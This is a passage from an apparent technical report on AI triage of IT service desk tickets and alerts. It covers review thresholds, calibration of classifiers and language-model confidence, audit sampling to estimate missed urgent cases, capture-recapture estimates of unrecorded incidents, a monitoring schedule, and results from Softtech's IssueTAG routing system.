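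Missed problems also take a long time to find because they are rare. About three real problems remain among the 9,754 alerts the AI did not flag, or one in 3,250. If a 2-minute review catches 70% of them, checking every unflagged alert saves time only when a missed problem would waste more than about 9,300 minutes of work. An outage that stops 310 people from working for half an hour would reach that figure, but a full disk on a test machine would not.

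### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold sends more cases to people and lets fewer errors through, but each further step costs more. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, measured this on a public set of 47,837 IT tickets in eight categories. One of the classifiers was logistic regression, a standard statistical model, working from the words in each ticket. Scaled to 10,000 tickets, its results on the test data were:

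| Threshold | Tickets sent to people | Wrong routes without review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,530 |
| 0.50 | 1,900 | 640 |
| 0.60 | 2,950 | 350 |
| 0.70 | 3,990 | 190 |
| 0.80 | 5,130 | 90 |
| 0.90 | 6,630 | 20 |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 takes about four extra reviews for each wrong route it prevents. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 takes about 22. Gupta assumed that a wrong route costs five times as much as having a person triage the ticket. Under that assumption, 0.60 was the cheapest of these settings and cut the total cost by 38% compared with routing everything automatically. The five-to-one ratio is illustrative, and a service desk would have to estimate its own.

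Gupta also assumed that people always route tickets correctly. At a threshold of 0.60, the tickets sent to people include about 1,180 that the AI got wrong. If reviewers caught only 70% of those, about 350 more tickets would be misrouted, doubling the total.

For alerts, the same reasoning favours escalating many that are probably harmless. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, assume that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The break-even probability is then 1/(1 + 10), or about 9.1%, so the system should escalate any alert at least that likely to be an attack and close the rest.

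In a simulation on a public set of network records, a model that used a 50% probability cut-off for escalation missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. A second version with a 9.1% cut-off missed 77 attacks and raised 18,007 false alarms. It also used corrected probabilities, so the lower cut-off may not explain the whole improvement. No analysts took part, so it is unclear whether a real team could have worked through the extra alerts.

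### When the review queue is full

The break-even rule doesn't account for how many reviewers are on shift. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) apply queueing theory to this problem in *Queue & AI*, and their formula shows that waiting times rise steeply as the workload nears capacity. One reviewer who spends an average of 2 minutes on a ticket, with a lot of variation, can handle 30 an hour. If 24 tickets arrive an hour, the average wait is 8 minutes. At 27 it is 18 minutes, and at 29 it is nearly an hour. At 30 or more, the queue keeps growing.

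While a reviewer checks one ticket, the others wait, so a long queue increases the time lost to each review. If the delay to other tickets raises r from 2 minutes to 6, the threshold at d = 0.7 and L = 60 falls from 0.952 to 0.857. Bartolucci and Vivo find the same effect in their model, where a sensible reviewer under pressure checks fewer cases and spends less time on each. In one example, the reviewer's cut-off rose from an 11% chance of error to 33% as risky cases became more common and the queue grew. A major outage would produce these conditions, because it brings many tickets at once and makes each mistake more serious. The paper derives its results mathematically and does not test them on real reviewers.

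When there isn't time to review every case, a provider can decide in advance which ones to check. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that, for yes-or-no decisions with accurate probabilities, checking the cases nearest to 50% produces the most correct answers. But this method counts every error equally. A better method is to rank cases by the time a review is expected to save, (1 − p)dL − r, where p is the probability that the AI is right, d is the chance that the reviewer corrects an error, L is the minutes lost to an uncorrected error, and r is the minutes a review takes. If d = 0.7 and r = 2, reviewing a mouse request with p = 0.7 and L = 10 saves an expected 0.1 minutes. Reviewing a possible outage with p = 0.97 and L = 600 saves an expected 10.6 minutes, so the outage should go first even though the AI is much surer about it.

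The provider must also decide what happens to tickets that reviewers don't get to. If these tickets wait, some will miss their deadlines. If the software releases them after a time limit, it will act on them without approval, even though it is still set to require approval first.

### Calibration

All these calculations use p, the true probability that the AI is right, but the software supplies a confidence score. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. A model is calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are right.

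To check this, a provider collects tickets with known correct answers, groups them into bands by score and works out the accuracy in each band. Subtracting neighbouring rows of Gupta's results gives such a check for the logistic regression model:

| Confidence score | Share of tickets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 19% | 53% |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 11% | 73% |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 10% | 85% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 11% | 91% |
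| 0.80 to 0.90 | 15% | 96% |
| 0.90 and above | 34% | 99% |

This model is underconfident. Gupta's costs imply that the AI should route a ticket alone when it has at least an 80% chance of being right, and the table shows that it reaches that probability at a score of about 0.60, which is why 0.60 was the cheapest threshold. An administrator who correctly calculated the 80% break-even probability and set the threshold to 0.80 would have sent 2,180 more tickets per 10,000 to human review and paid 18% more overall.

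Researchers often reduce calibration to one number. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of cases in each. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better for both. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, a model that gives every answer the same score, equal to its overall accuracy, has an ECE of zero. Its scores are useless for deciding which tickets to check because they are all the same.

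Calibration can also look good overall and be very poor for one category. Suppose 1,000 tickets score 0.95, of which 900 are password problems and 100 are payment faults. If the AI is right on 98% of the password tickets and 68% of the payment tickets, its overall accuracy is 95%, matching the score. A check of the whole score band would pass even though the AI got about a third of the payment tickets wrong. The provider needs to run the check separately for each important category, and for each customer if customers differ. It also needs correct answers for tickets that normally skip review, and has to get them from an audit sample.

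### Why scores fail after a change

A calibration check covers only the tickets in its sample, so its results may not hold after the service desk changes. If a company splits its network team in two, a classifier trained on old tickets will keep choosing the old team with the same high scores. A new product is harder still, because it may have no label yet. If tickets about a new payroll app look like tickets about the old expenses app, the classifier may confidently label them as expenses tickets. A new ticket template can cause errors even if users' problems stay the same. For example, a form that adds "access request" to every ticket may lead the classifier to send hardware faults to the accounts team.

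Gupta's data can't show how quickly this happens, because the training and test tickets came from the same random split. Yu and colleagues tested it by taking a model trained on one station of the Columbia River, where it was wrong about 7% of the time, and applying it to ten other stations. Its error rates there ranged from 34% to 83%, but its confidence scores flagged only 8% to 36% of days for review. A separate check of whether the new data resembled the training data flagged every day at all ten stations. Reviewing everything is a lot of work, but it is sensible until somebody recalibrates the model. Rivers differ more from one another than most service desks do, but a provider that moves a model from a hospital's service desk to a design studio's should expect some of the same problems.

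Prompts need the same care as ticket templates. When Gupta gave one small language model stricter instructions and allowed longer answers, its accuracy rose from 24.5% to 32% with example tickets in the prompt and fell from 34.5% to 25% without them. A provider should therefore repeat the calibration check after any change to the prompt or model, as well as after a reorganisation, and send more tickets to people until it has the results.

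### Language models' stated confidence

A traditional classifier calculates a probability for each label. With a language model, the usual method is to ask for a confidence figure in the answer, which the model generates like any other text. Researchers in IT operations have worked on this problem for several years. *PACE-LM* (2023), for example, added a separate step to estimate confidence in GPT-4's explanations of cloud incidents.

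Gupta asked four small language models to label 1,000 of the IT tickets, with and without examples. All were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.33 and 0.59. GPT-4o-mini with examples gave a confidence of 1.000 on every ticket but was right on only 45.9% of them. Gupta then replaced each confidence score with the accuracy observed at that level on 500 other tickets. This brought the ECE below 0.05, but GPT-4o-mini's score was now 0.480 on every ticket, which was no more useful for finding the wrong labels.

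After recalibration, seven of the eight set-ups never reached the 0.80 break-even point and would have sent every ticket to a person. The eighth would have routed 19 of 1,000 tickets automatically. These models were given at most 24 examples and no category definitions, while the traditional classifiers were trained on 33,486 labelled tickets. A stronger model with proper definitions would probably do better.

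Larger models give better confidence scores, but not reliable ones. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, and so best, Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, so a provider can't assume an upgrade improves calibration.

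Agents that search for evidence seem to have a similar problem. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had flagship models from six companies answer questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents. The models answered 82.9% to 89.4% of the questions correctly when the folder held only the relevant documents, and 67.5% to 80.5% when it also held irrelevant ones. According to Sánchez, the models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. If so, a confidence threshold would do little to separate good answers from bad ones. On very hard problems, stated confidence can be far higher than the success rate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in mathematics. Its average stated chance of success was 62%, but it resolved about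 10%. Few tickets resemble open conjectures, but a fault that nobody has seen before may be closer to one than a routine request such as a password reset.

Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tried this with three Claude models on 48 hard science questions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most consistent answers, with at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, but its most common answer was right only 58% of the time. A score could also come from the model's internal state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain fairly accurate information about whether their answers are right, but that this information is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Reading it requires access to the model's internals,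 which a provider that rents a model over the internet doesn't normally have.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

Researchers call the method described so far selective prediction. The model itself is unchanged. It answers when its score is high enough and otherwise passes the case on. The method relies on wrong answers tending to get lower scores than right ones, and on future cases resembling the ones used to set the threshold.

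Learning to defer also accounts for human performance. The system learns from past human decisions which cases people handle better than the AI. For example, if the AI is right on 80% of tickets about an old mainframe and the service desk on only 60%, the AI would keep those tickets even with a mediocre confidence score. The provider needs records of its reviewers' decisions along with the correct answers. The method also assumes that the same kinds of reviewers will be on shift later, which stops being true when staff turn over.

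The extra complexity doesn't always lower costs. Yu and colleagues compared a plain confidence threshold with a method that used six kinds of signals to predict errors, and with two simplified versions of learning to defer. For their main model, the plain threshold had the lowest cost, at 0.416 review units a day, against 0.567 for the six-signal method and more than 1 for both versions of learning to defer. Those two learned from simulated experts, so the comparison may be unfair to them. The six-signal method beat the plain threshold on six of 12 other models. A provider would do well to start with calibrated scores and a separate L for each category, and add more only if it lowers costs on its own tickets.

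### Confidently wrong cases

Even perfectly calibrated scores leave errors above the threshold. If the hypothetical provider's 9,000 unreviewed tickets a month have an average calibrated score of 0.98, about 180 of them are triaged incorrectly. Raising the threshold would send the lowest-scoring errors to a person, but those with the highest scores would remain unreviewed.

If the scores are inaccurate, there may be far more than 180, and the threshold won't reveal them because wrong answers with high confidence skip review. GPT-4o-mini gave wrong answers with a stated confidence of 1.000 on 541 of Gupta's 1,000 tickets. At a threshold of 0.99, all 541 would have gone to the wrong team without review.

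## Estimating the cases the AI missed

Gupta could count GPT-4o-mini's confident errors because the public data set included the correct labels. A service desk has to estimate how many its own AI makes, most reliably from an audit sample. Incidents that never produced a ticket or an alert can't be sampled, so the provider has to estimate their number with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Reopened tickets and similar signs are available sooner than either estimate, but they don't give an overall error rate.

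### Why reviewed cases give the wrong recall

Suppose the hypothetical provider wants to know its AI's recall for urgent tickets. Last month staff recognised 210 tickets as urgent. The AI had ranked 204 of them correctly, and reviewers corrected the other six, so recall appears to be 204/210, or 97%. But staff recognised most of these tickets because the AI either ranked them urgent or was unsure about them. The 210 don't include urgent tickets that the AI confidently ranked as routine. If there were 90 of those, recall was only 204/300, or 68%.

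Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give the example of a scan that screens 500 people for cancer in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among the people biopsied, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But if five in 40 people with normal scans have cancer, about 50 of the 400 do. Scaling both groups up to their full size lowers recall to 57%.

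This correction assumes that the 40 people resemble the other 360, which is doubtful if doctors chose the 40 because of other symptoms. A service desk has the same problem if it rechecks only the routine tickets that users complain about. The correction is also unstable when there are few missed cases. In the scan example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the estimated recall from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also cite a study of a cervical cancer test in which the corrected recall was 100% because no missed cases were found. One missed case would have reduced that estimate to 70%.

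Reviewing more of the low-confidence tickets doesn't help estimate how many urgent tickets the AI missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels from reviewed cases alone cannot put any useful limit on the number of missed ones. The review results could be the same whether every unreviewed ticket that month was routine or every one was urgent.

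### What 300 checks can show

The provider draws 300 of the 9,000 unreviewed tickets at random and has people check them. They find three urgent tickets that the AI ranked as routine. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests about 90 such tickets a month.

A different sample of 300 tickets could easily have contained one error or six instead of three. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a range of error rates compatible with the result. At the lower limit, a sample of this size would contain three or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit it would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For three errors in 300 tickets, the limits are 0.2% and 2.9%, or roughly 19 to 260 tickets a month. The AI's recall for urgent tickets is therefore somewhere between 43% and 89%, which rules out the 97% that the reviewed cases suggested.

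If the auditors find no errors at all, the upper limit with 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of tickets checked. This is close to 3/n. For 300 tickets it comes to 1%, so there could still be about 90 urgent tickets a month that the AI ranked as routine. A report that says "we checked 300 tickets and found no errors" should include that number.

Larger samples narrow the range slowly. If auditors check 900 tickets over three months and find nine errors, the estimate is still 90 a month, but the range shrinks to about 41 to 170, provided the error rate stayed the same. Showing with 95% confidence that the AI missed fewer than ten urgent tickets in a month takes far more work, because auditors would have to check about 2,300 of the 9,000 tickets and find no errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no valid method of choosing tickets can avoid this. Halving the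 allowed number of misses roughly doubles the number of checks.

A provider may prefer to start from a recall target. *SemReuse* (2026), a paper on database queries, shows that if staff have found G real cases and the target recall is t, they can have missed at most G(1 − t)/t. The provider's AI and reviewers together found 210 urgent tickets, so for a recall of 90% they can have missed at most 23. To show this, reviewers would need to make about 1,100 checks without finding a missed urgent ticket.

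All of these figures assume that the auditors are always right. If they notice only 70% of the errors, the estimate based on three errors found rises from 90 a month to about 129. Mistaking routine tickets for urgent ones can matter even more. An auditor who does this with 1% of routine tickets would report about three errors in 300 even if the AI had made none. Having a second person confirm the few errors an audit finds takes little work, so the provider should always do it.

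The provider also can't use the same sample both to fix the AI and to show that the fix worked. If engineers rewrite the prompt after reading the three missed tickets, the new version will probably get those three right, regardless of how it handles other tickets. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a fresh sample after any such change.

### Sampling risky categories more heavily

A simple random sample of 300 contains mostly password resets and other routine requests. Suppose 900 of the 9,000 unreviewed tickets concern critical services such as payments. A simple random sample would include only about 30 of them. The provider could instead check 150 tickets about critical services and 150 of the rest, with these invented results:

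| Group | Unreviewed tickets | Checked | Errors found | Each checked ticket stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical services | 900 | 150 | 6 | 6 tickets | 36 |
| Everything else | 8,100 | 150 | 1 | 54 tickets | 54 |
| Total | 9,000 | 300 | 7 | | 90 |

The estimate needs the weights in the fifth column because risky tickets make up a far larger share of the sample than of the service desk's workload. The weighted estimate is 90 errors a month, whereas scaling up the seven errors in 300 tickets without weights would give 210.

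The main benefit is better information about critical services, where the estimate is now roughly 13 to 77 errors a month. The total is no more precise than before, because each error found among the other tickets adds 54 to the estimate. A provider that cares most about the total should move some of its checks back to the larger group.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) studies how social media companies can estimate how much illegal content their filters miss. In the paper's simulations, using a trained classifier to group posts by risk reduced the number that people had to label for a good estimate of recall. A service desk could group its tickets or alerts by the AI's confidence scores, the affected service or both.

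Missed cases often cluster. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labelled job adverts as remote or not. It was almost always right when it labelled an advert as remote, so somebody who checked only those adverts would have found few errors. Four of the ten job groups contained 69% of the remote adverts it missed. These groups contained most of the remote jobs, and the model was not especially bad at labelling them. A service desk should take extra samples from the categories where urgent tickets are common, even if the AI seems to handle them well.

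The provider should also be careful with results for individual customers. If it has 20 customers of equal size, a simple random sample of 300 tickets contains about 15 from each. Even if reviewers find no errors in a customer's 15 tickets, that customer's error rate could still be as high as 18%, so estimating a separate rate for each customer requires either many more checks or several months of data.

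### Hiding the AI's answer from auditors

An auditor who can see that the AI ranked a ticket Normal may simply agree. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how this kind of agreement affects evaluation. People labelled quotations with or without suggestions from a language model, and the researchers scored models against each set of labels. Against labels from people who had worked alone, GPT-4 scored 0.47 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The models scored significantly higher against labels from people who had reviewed suggestions, because those people's answers had moved towards the models' answers. Labelling quotations is more subjective than triage, so the effect on a service desk may be smaller.

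*Governance by Evidence* (2025) used a blind audit to check an automated pipeline that had classified 19,405 research papers. A person reviewed a sample of 1,000 papers that matched the sources of the full set, and saw the source text but not the AI's labels or reasons. Based on the audit, the researchers multiplied one of the AI's main counts by 0.415.

For tickets, blinding takes some preparation because the priority field is on the same screen as the user's message. The auditor should first see only the original text, the affected service and the customer's priority table, and choose a priority. She can then open the full history to see what the fault was. Keeping the two steps separate shows whether the AI overlooked something in the ticket or the ticket contained too little information for anyone to judge.

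Mixing in some tickets that staff know were urgent also helps. If only one ticket in 100 contains an error, auditors may stop looking carefully, as Lijo's AI reviewer did when it believed that errors were rare. The known tickets keep auditors alert and let the provider estimate what share of errors they notice, which it can use to correct its figures. These tickets must not count towards the AI's error rate.

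### Capture-recapture for incidents nobody recorded

An audit can only sample recorded incidents. If a payment page fails for ten minutes but no monitor fires and no user calls, there is no record to sample. Capture-recapture can estimate the number of such incidents by comparing the incidents that two detection methods find.

Suppose monitors detect 80 incidents in a quarter and users report 50. Staff match the two lists and find 30 incidents on both, so 100 incidents are known. The monitors caught 30 of the 50 that users reported, or 60%. If the monitors caught 60% of all incidents, the total is 80/0.6, or about 133.

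This simple estimate tends to be slightly too high when the numbers are small. Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2023), in *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation*, set out the usual correction, the Chapman estimator:

total = (80 + 1)(50 + 1)/(30 + 1) − 1 ≈ 132

That leaves about 32 incidents that neither route found. The standard formula for the estimator's variance gives a 95% interval of about 110 to 155 for the total, so the number of missed incidents is between about 10 and 55 if the method's assumptions hold.

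According to Zult and colleagues, the method assumes that the set of incidents doesn't change during the count, that staff can match records correctly, that at least one of the two routes is equally likely to detect every incident, and that the routes are independent. Matching is difficult because a monitor might record "database latency" while a user writes "the shop is slow". If staff fail to match five of the 30 shared incidents, the estimate of missed incidents rises from 32 to 53.

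The method also works badly with few cases. In one of Zult and colleagues' simulations, each route found 15% of 100 real cases. The simple estimate of the total averaged 146 and the Chapman estimate averaged 92. A provider should therefore combine data from small customers or use a longer period.

### When the two routes are not independent

The independence assumption causes the most trouble. Large outages set off monitors and also annoy users, while small faults may do neither. Suppose there were really 200 incidents in the quarter, 40 large and 160 small:

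| | Incidents | Found by monitors | Reported by users | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 | 32 | 30 | 24 | 2 |
| Small | 160 | 48 | 20 | 6 | 98 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

The totals for monitors, users and both are the same as before, so the Chapman estimate is still 132. But the two routes missed 100 incidents, not 32. Nearly all of the missed incidents were small, which makes the misses less serious unless small faults are early signs of large ones. If the provider applies the formula to large and small incidents separately, the two estimates add up to about 186, much closer to the true total.

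Dependence between the two lists can also make the estimate too high. If engineers repair a fault soon after the monitor fires, users never notice it and don't report it, so fewer incidents appear on both lists.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, express dependence as an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means that the routes are independent. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of a user report are three times as high for incidents that monitors detect as for those they don't. The number of missed incidents is the odds ratio multiplied by 50 × 20/30:

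| Odds ratio | Missed incidents |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 |
| 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 67 |
| 3 | 100 |

The two lists can't show which row is correct, because calculating the odds ratio requires the number of missed incidents, which is unknown. Sun and colleagues recommend choosing a plausible range of odds ratios and reporting the range of results. A provider that expects an odds ratio between 1 and 3 would report 33 to 100 missed incidents, before allowing for chance. A third list, such as reports from customers' own engineers, would help test the assumed range.

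Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease*, simulated 5,000 cases of disease and three surveillance systems. In some versions of the simulation, one system passed 30% or 40% of its cases to another. No estimator was accurate in every version, and in the most complicated one the better methods were 20% to 30% off. They cite earlier advice to merge lists that depend heavily on each other. On a service desk, this means two monitors that read the same measurements should count as one source. If staff publish an outage on a status page and users then report it, those reports should not count as a separate detection.

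A second AI model is a cheap option for the other route, but two language models are likely to miss the same vague tickets. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used two automated searches on a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. One flagged 49 markets, the other flagged 56, and 30 were on both lists, which gives an estimated total of about 91. The paper does not treat this total as reliable, since two classifiers may well miss the same cases.

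A random sample can be used to estimate how many cases a non-random search missed. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers a retirement community where residents can volunteer for a disease test. Volunteers are more likely to be ill, so their results are a poor guide to everyone else's health. The paper proposes also testing a small random sample of residents. Because chance decides who is in the sample, it is independent of who volunteered. The estimated total is the number of cases found among volunteers, plus the number of new cases in the random sample divided by the share of residents sampled. In the paper's simulations, this estimate was much more precise than one based on the random sample alone.

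The provider's ticket audit works the same way. Staff already know of 210 urgent tickets, and an audit of one in 30 unreviewed tickets finds three more, so the estimated total is 210 + 3 × 30 = 300. To estimate unrecorded incidents, the provider could pick random hours for each service and have an engineer search the logs from those hours for failures. This takes more work than comparing two lists, but it doesn't require guessing an odds ratio.

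### Indirect signals

Between audits, the provider can find signs of missed cases in ordinary service desk records. It can also plant test cases, which are made-up tickets or alerts with known answers, whenever it wants another signal.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopened ticket | The AI closed it too early | Days | Users who give up or open a new ticket |
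| Reassignment | The AI chose the wrong team | Hours or days | Wrong teams that keep the ticket |
| Repeat contact | A wrong closure or a failed fix | Days or weeks | Users who give up, and contacts that staff can't match |
| Priority raised later | The AI ranked it too low | When a person opens it or the user complains | Tickets that staff fix late without correcting the priority |
| Ticket left untouched | A low rank or a neglected queue | Hours, with a short enough limit | Anything the AI closed or suppressed |
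| Look-back after a major incident | Early warnings that the AI dismissed | After the damage | Misses that never led to a major incident |
| Planted test case | Failure on a known urgent case | Minutes | Faults that nobody thought to plant |

A low reopening rate is weak evidence that the AI closes tickets correctly. *AskALCF* (2026) describes an AI support system for supercomputer users and analyzes 2,211 ticket threads. Of the threads marked complete, 18% were not resolved, and 319 resolved threads had never been marked complete. Repeat contacts can reveal some of the unresolved tickets, but only if the software links a user's new ticket to the old one. Matching tickets by user and affected service within two weeks would find many repeat contacts, along with some unrelated requests.

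How often staff reassign tickets or raise their priority depends on their habits. Some transfers are routine, such as when L1 passes a bug to L2. If managers reward teams for low transfer rates, teams may keep tickets that belong elsewhere, and the rate will fall while service gets worse. These signals are more useful for comparing a category with its own past than for estimating an error rate.

Untouched tickets are the only signal from ordinary records that can prevent much of the harm. If a ticket about a critical service has gone unopened for an hour, the software can show it to a person whatever its priority. This would have helped the bank whose payment ticket waited from Monday to Wednesday. But this check misses tickets that the AI has already closed and alerts that were suppressed, because neither is waiting for a person to open it.

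An audit can show how much these signals miss. At three errors a month, a year of audits would find about 36 urgent tickets that the AI had ranked as routine. If 12 of those had also been reopened, reassigned or raised in priority, the signals would catch about a third of such errors. The provider could multiply its monthly count of confirmed errors from these signals by three to roughly estimate the total.

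A look-back gives the most detail about a single failure. After a major incident, staff find earlier tickets and alerts about the same fault and check what the AI did with each. The warnings will look obvious in hindsight, so staff should also count how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If the AI suppressed one disk warning before an outage and 2,000 identical but harmless ones, staff probably shouldn't respond by escalating all such warnings.

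### Planted test cases

The provider knows the right answer to each planted case, so it can test the AI's closures and suppressions without waiting for a complaint. Small samples limit this method too. If the AI correctly escalates all of 20 planted cases, its recall on cases of that kind could still be as low as 86%. Showing a recall of at least 95% requires 59 correct escalations in a row, and showing at least 99% requires 299.

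The best source of planted cases is probably old urgent tickets, reworded so that the AI can't match them to its training data. Some of the planted tickets should sound harmless. *TickIt* (2025), about a cloud company's system for escalating tickets with a language model, warns that tickets with similar descriptions can differ in severity depending on the product. A provider can test for this by planting the same description, such as "the server is slow", for both a test machine and the payment server. A good result applies only to the kinds of fault and rewording tested, so planted cases can't replace a random sample of real tickets.

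A planted case, such as a fake outage, should not wake an engineer or trigger an automatic restart, so the software has to stop the case after the AI's decision. The AI must not be able to recognise the case as a test from a label or an unusual sender. Afterwards, staff should delete planted cases from the service desk's statistics and training data.

### A monitoring schedule

A monthly audit is slow to detect a change in the error rate. Suppose an audit normally finds three errors in 300 tickets, and the provider investigates when it finds eight or more. If the error rate stays at 1%, this causes a false alarm in about one month in 100. If the rate doubles, the audit has about a one in four chance of finding eight or more errors that month. If it triples, the chance is about two in three. The provider therefore also needs faster signals, which software can monitor for sudden shifts, as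 the company Softtech does with its triage model's accuracy.

The schedule below is a starting point for the hypothetical provider. Except for the audit limit of eight, its triggers are judgements, and a provider should adjust them once it has a few months of its own data.

| Measure | Frequency | Owner | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-ranked and untouched tickets about critical services | Several times a day | Incident manager | Any urgent ticket: correct it and search for similar ones the same day |
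| Reopened tickets, reassignments, repeat contacts and raised priorities, by category and customer | Weekly | Service desk manager | Twice the recent average: check 50 tickets in that category |
| Planted test cases | Weekly, and before any change to the model, prompt or rules | Incident manager | A missed critical case: require approval for that category or delay the change |
| Blind audit of 300 unreviewed tickets | Monthly, and after any major change | A quality manager who doesn't run the AI | Eight or more urgent tickets ranked as routine: raise the threshold and investigate |
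| Random sample of suppressed alerts | Monthly | Service owner | Any real incident: suspend the rule until somebody has reviewed it |
| Capture-recapture, and the share of incidents first reported by people | Quarterly | Service owner | A rise in two successive quarters: add monitors for the faults that users found |
| Look-back | After every major incident | Incident manager | Any dismissed warning: audit similar tickets and alerts |

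The monthly audit takes 20 hours at four minutes a ticket. The quality manager should have the authority to raise the threshold without asking the team that runs the AI, since that team may be under pressure to keep the number of reviews low.

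## Results from ticket triage systems in daily use

Most studies of automatic ticket routing test a model on old tickets, so its mistakes don't delay anyone. *Automated Issue Assignment* (Aktas and Yilmaz, 2020) reports what happened when a company let a model route every new ticket. Microsoft has published a similar account of a system on Azure. Both systems predate the current generation of language models. ByteDance, NatWest and Nokia have since described systems that use language models, but they report fewer results from daily use.

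### IssueTAG at Softtech

Softtech maintains software for IsBank, Turkey's largest private bank, and receives about 350 fault reports a day. Before 2018, fifty help desk clerks at the bank took the calls, fixed simple problems and sent the software faults to one of about 53 development teams. To choose a team, they searched spreadsheets that matched keywords to teams. If they chose wrongly, the ticket usually came back to them, and this could happen several times.

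Softtech's replacement, IssueTAG, is a classifier that uses the words in a ticket to choose a team for it. The company compared several kinds of model and chose a linear support vector machine, a standard statistical method, because it was the most accurate and trained in under four minutes. One combination of five models took 40 times as long to train and was less accurate.

The model needed a lot of recent data. When Softtech trained it on one month of tickets, it was right on 73% of the next month's tickets on average. Training it on a month from a year earlier gave only 52% accuracy. Training it on the previous 12 months gave 82%, so Softtech retrains the model every month on a year of tickets.

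At first, the company let clerks press a button to see the model's suggestion, which they could change or ignore. After three months, on 12 January 2018, IssueTAG began to route every new report, and clerks could no longer change its choice. If a ticket reached the wrong team, that team's support staff now passed it on directly instead of returning it to the clerks.

This is review after action by the receiving team. Softtech chose it because the model sent most misassigned tickets to a team related to the right one. Related teams knew each other's work and could correct a mistake faster than a clerk with little technical training. The clerks' managers also wanted to give up ticket assignment, since wrong assignments caused arguments with the development teams.

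Softtech measured accuracy as the share of each day's tickets that went first to the team that eventually closed them. ServiceNow's claim to handle 90% of requests has no such clear definition. Softtech's daily accuracy averaged 0.864 when clerks chose the team and 0.831 when IssueTAG did. At 380 tickets a day, the average after deployment, the difference is about 12 more misrouted tickets a day.

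The clerks' average includes an unusually bad period. In 2017 the bank moved part of its core system off mainframes, and three new teams took over one team's work. The clerks' accuracy fell from 0.889 to 0.819 and took about two and a half months to recover to 0.879. IssueTAG misrouted about 18 more tickets a day than clerks would at that recovered accuracy. But the episode shows that people also need time to learn a new structure.

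IssueTAG only assigns tickets to teams. It doesn't set priorities or close tickets, so its results don't measure how often a model would miss an urgent case.

### Why tickets closed sooner

IssueTAG was less accurate than the clerks, but tickets closed sooner after it was deployed. The mean time from opening to closing fell by about 16 hours, from 3.26 days in the two months before deployment to 2.61 days in the two months after.

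The model can account for only part of this. It saved the roughly 30 seconds a clerk spent choosing a team for each ticket, which adds up to about five months of one person's work a year but hardly shortens the handling time of any single ticket. Tickets may also have waited for a clerk to reach them, but Aktas and Yilmaz do not measure that delay.

The new way of correcting mistakes probably helped more. But to account for the whole improvement, it would have had to make the misrouted tickets, about 15% of the total, close more than four days sooner on average. That is possible for tickets that used to be passed back and forth between two companies, but the study doesn't report their closing times separately. It also had no comparison group, and the two periods covered different months, so the mix of faults may have changed.

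The gain therefore came from the redesigned process as a whole. A provider that installs a similar classifier but still sends every wrong assignment back to the service desk should not expect to save 16 hours a ticket. It could measure the effects of the correction rule and the classifier separately by changing the rule a few months before switching on the classifier.

Fourteen of the 30 support staff who receive the tickets answered a survey. All 14 agreed that IssueTAG shortened solution times, and 11 agreed that it was useful. One complained about delays when the receiving team doesn't know where a misrouted ticket belongs, or when the right team refuses to take it. A provider that copies Softtech's process needs someone with the authority to settle such disputes.

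### Detecting a fall in accuracy

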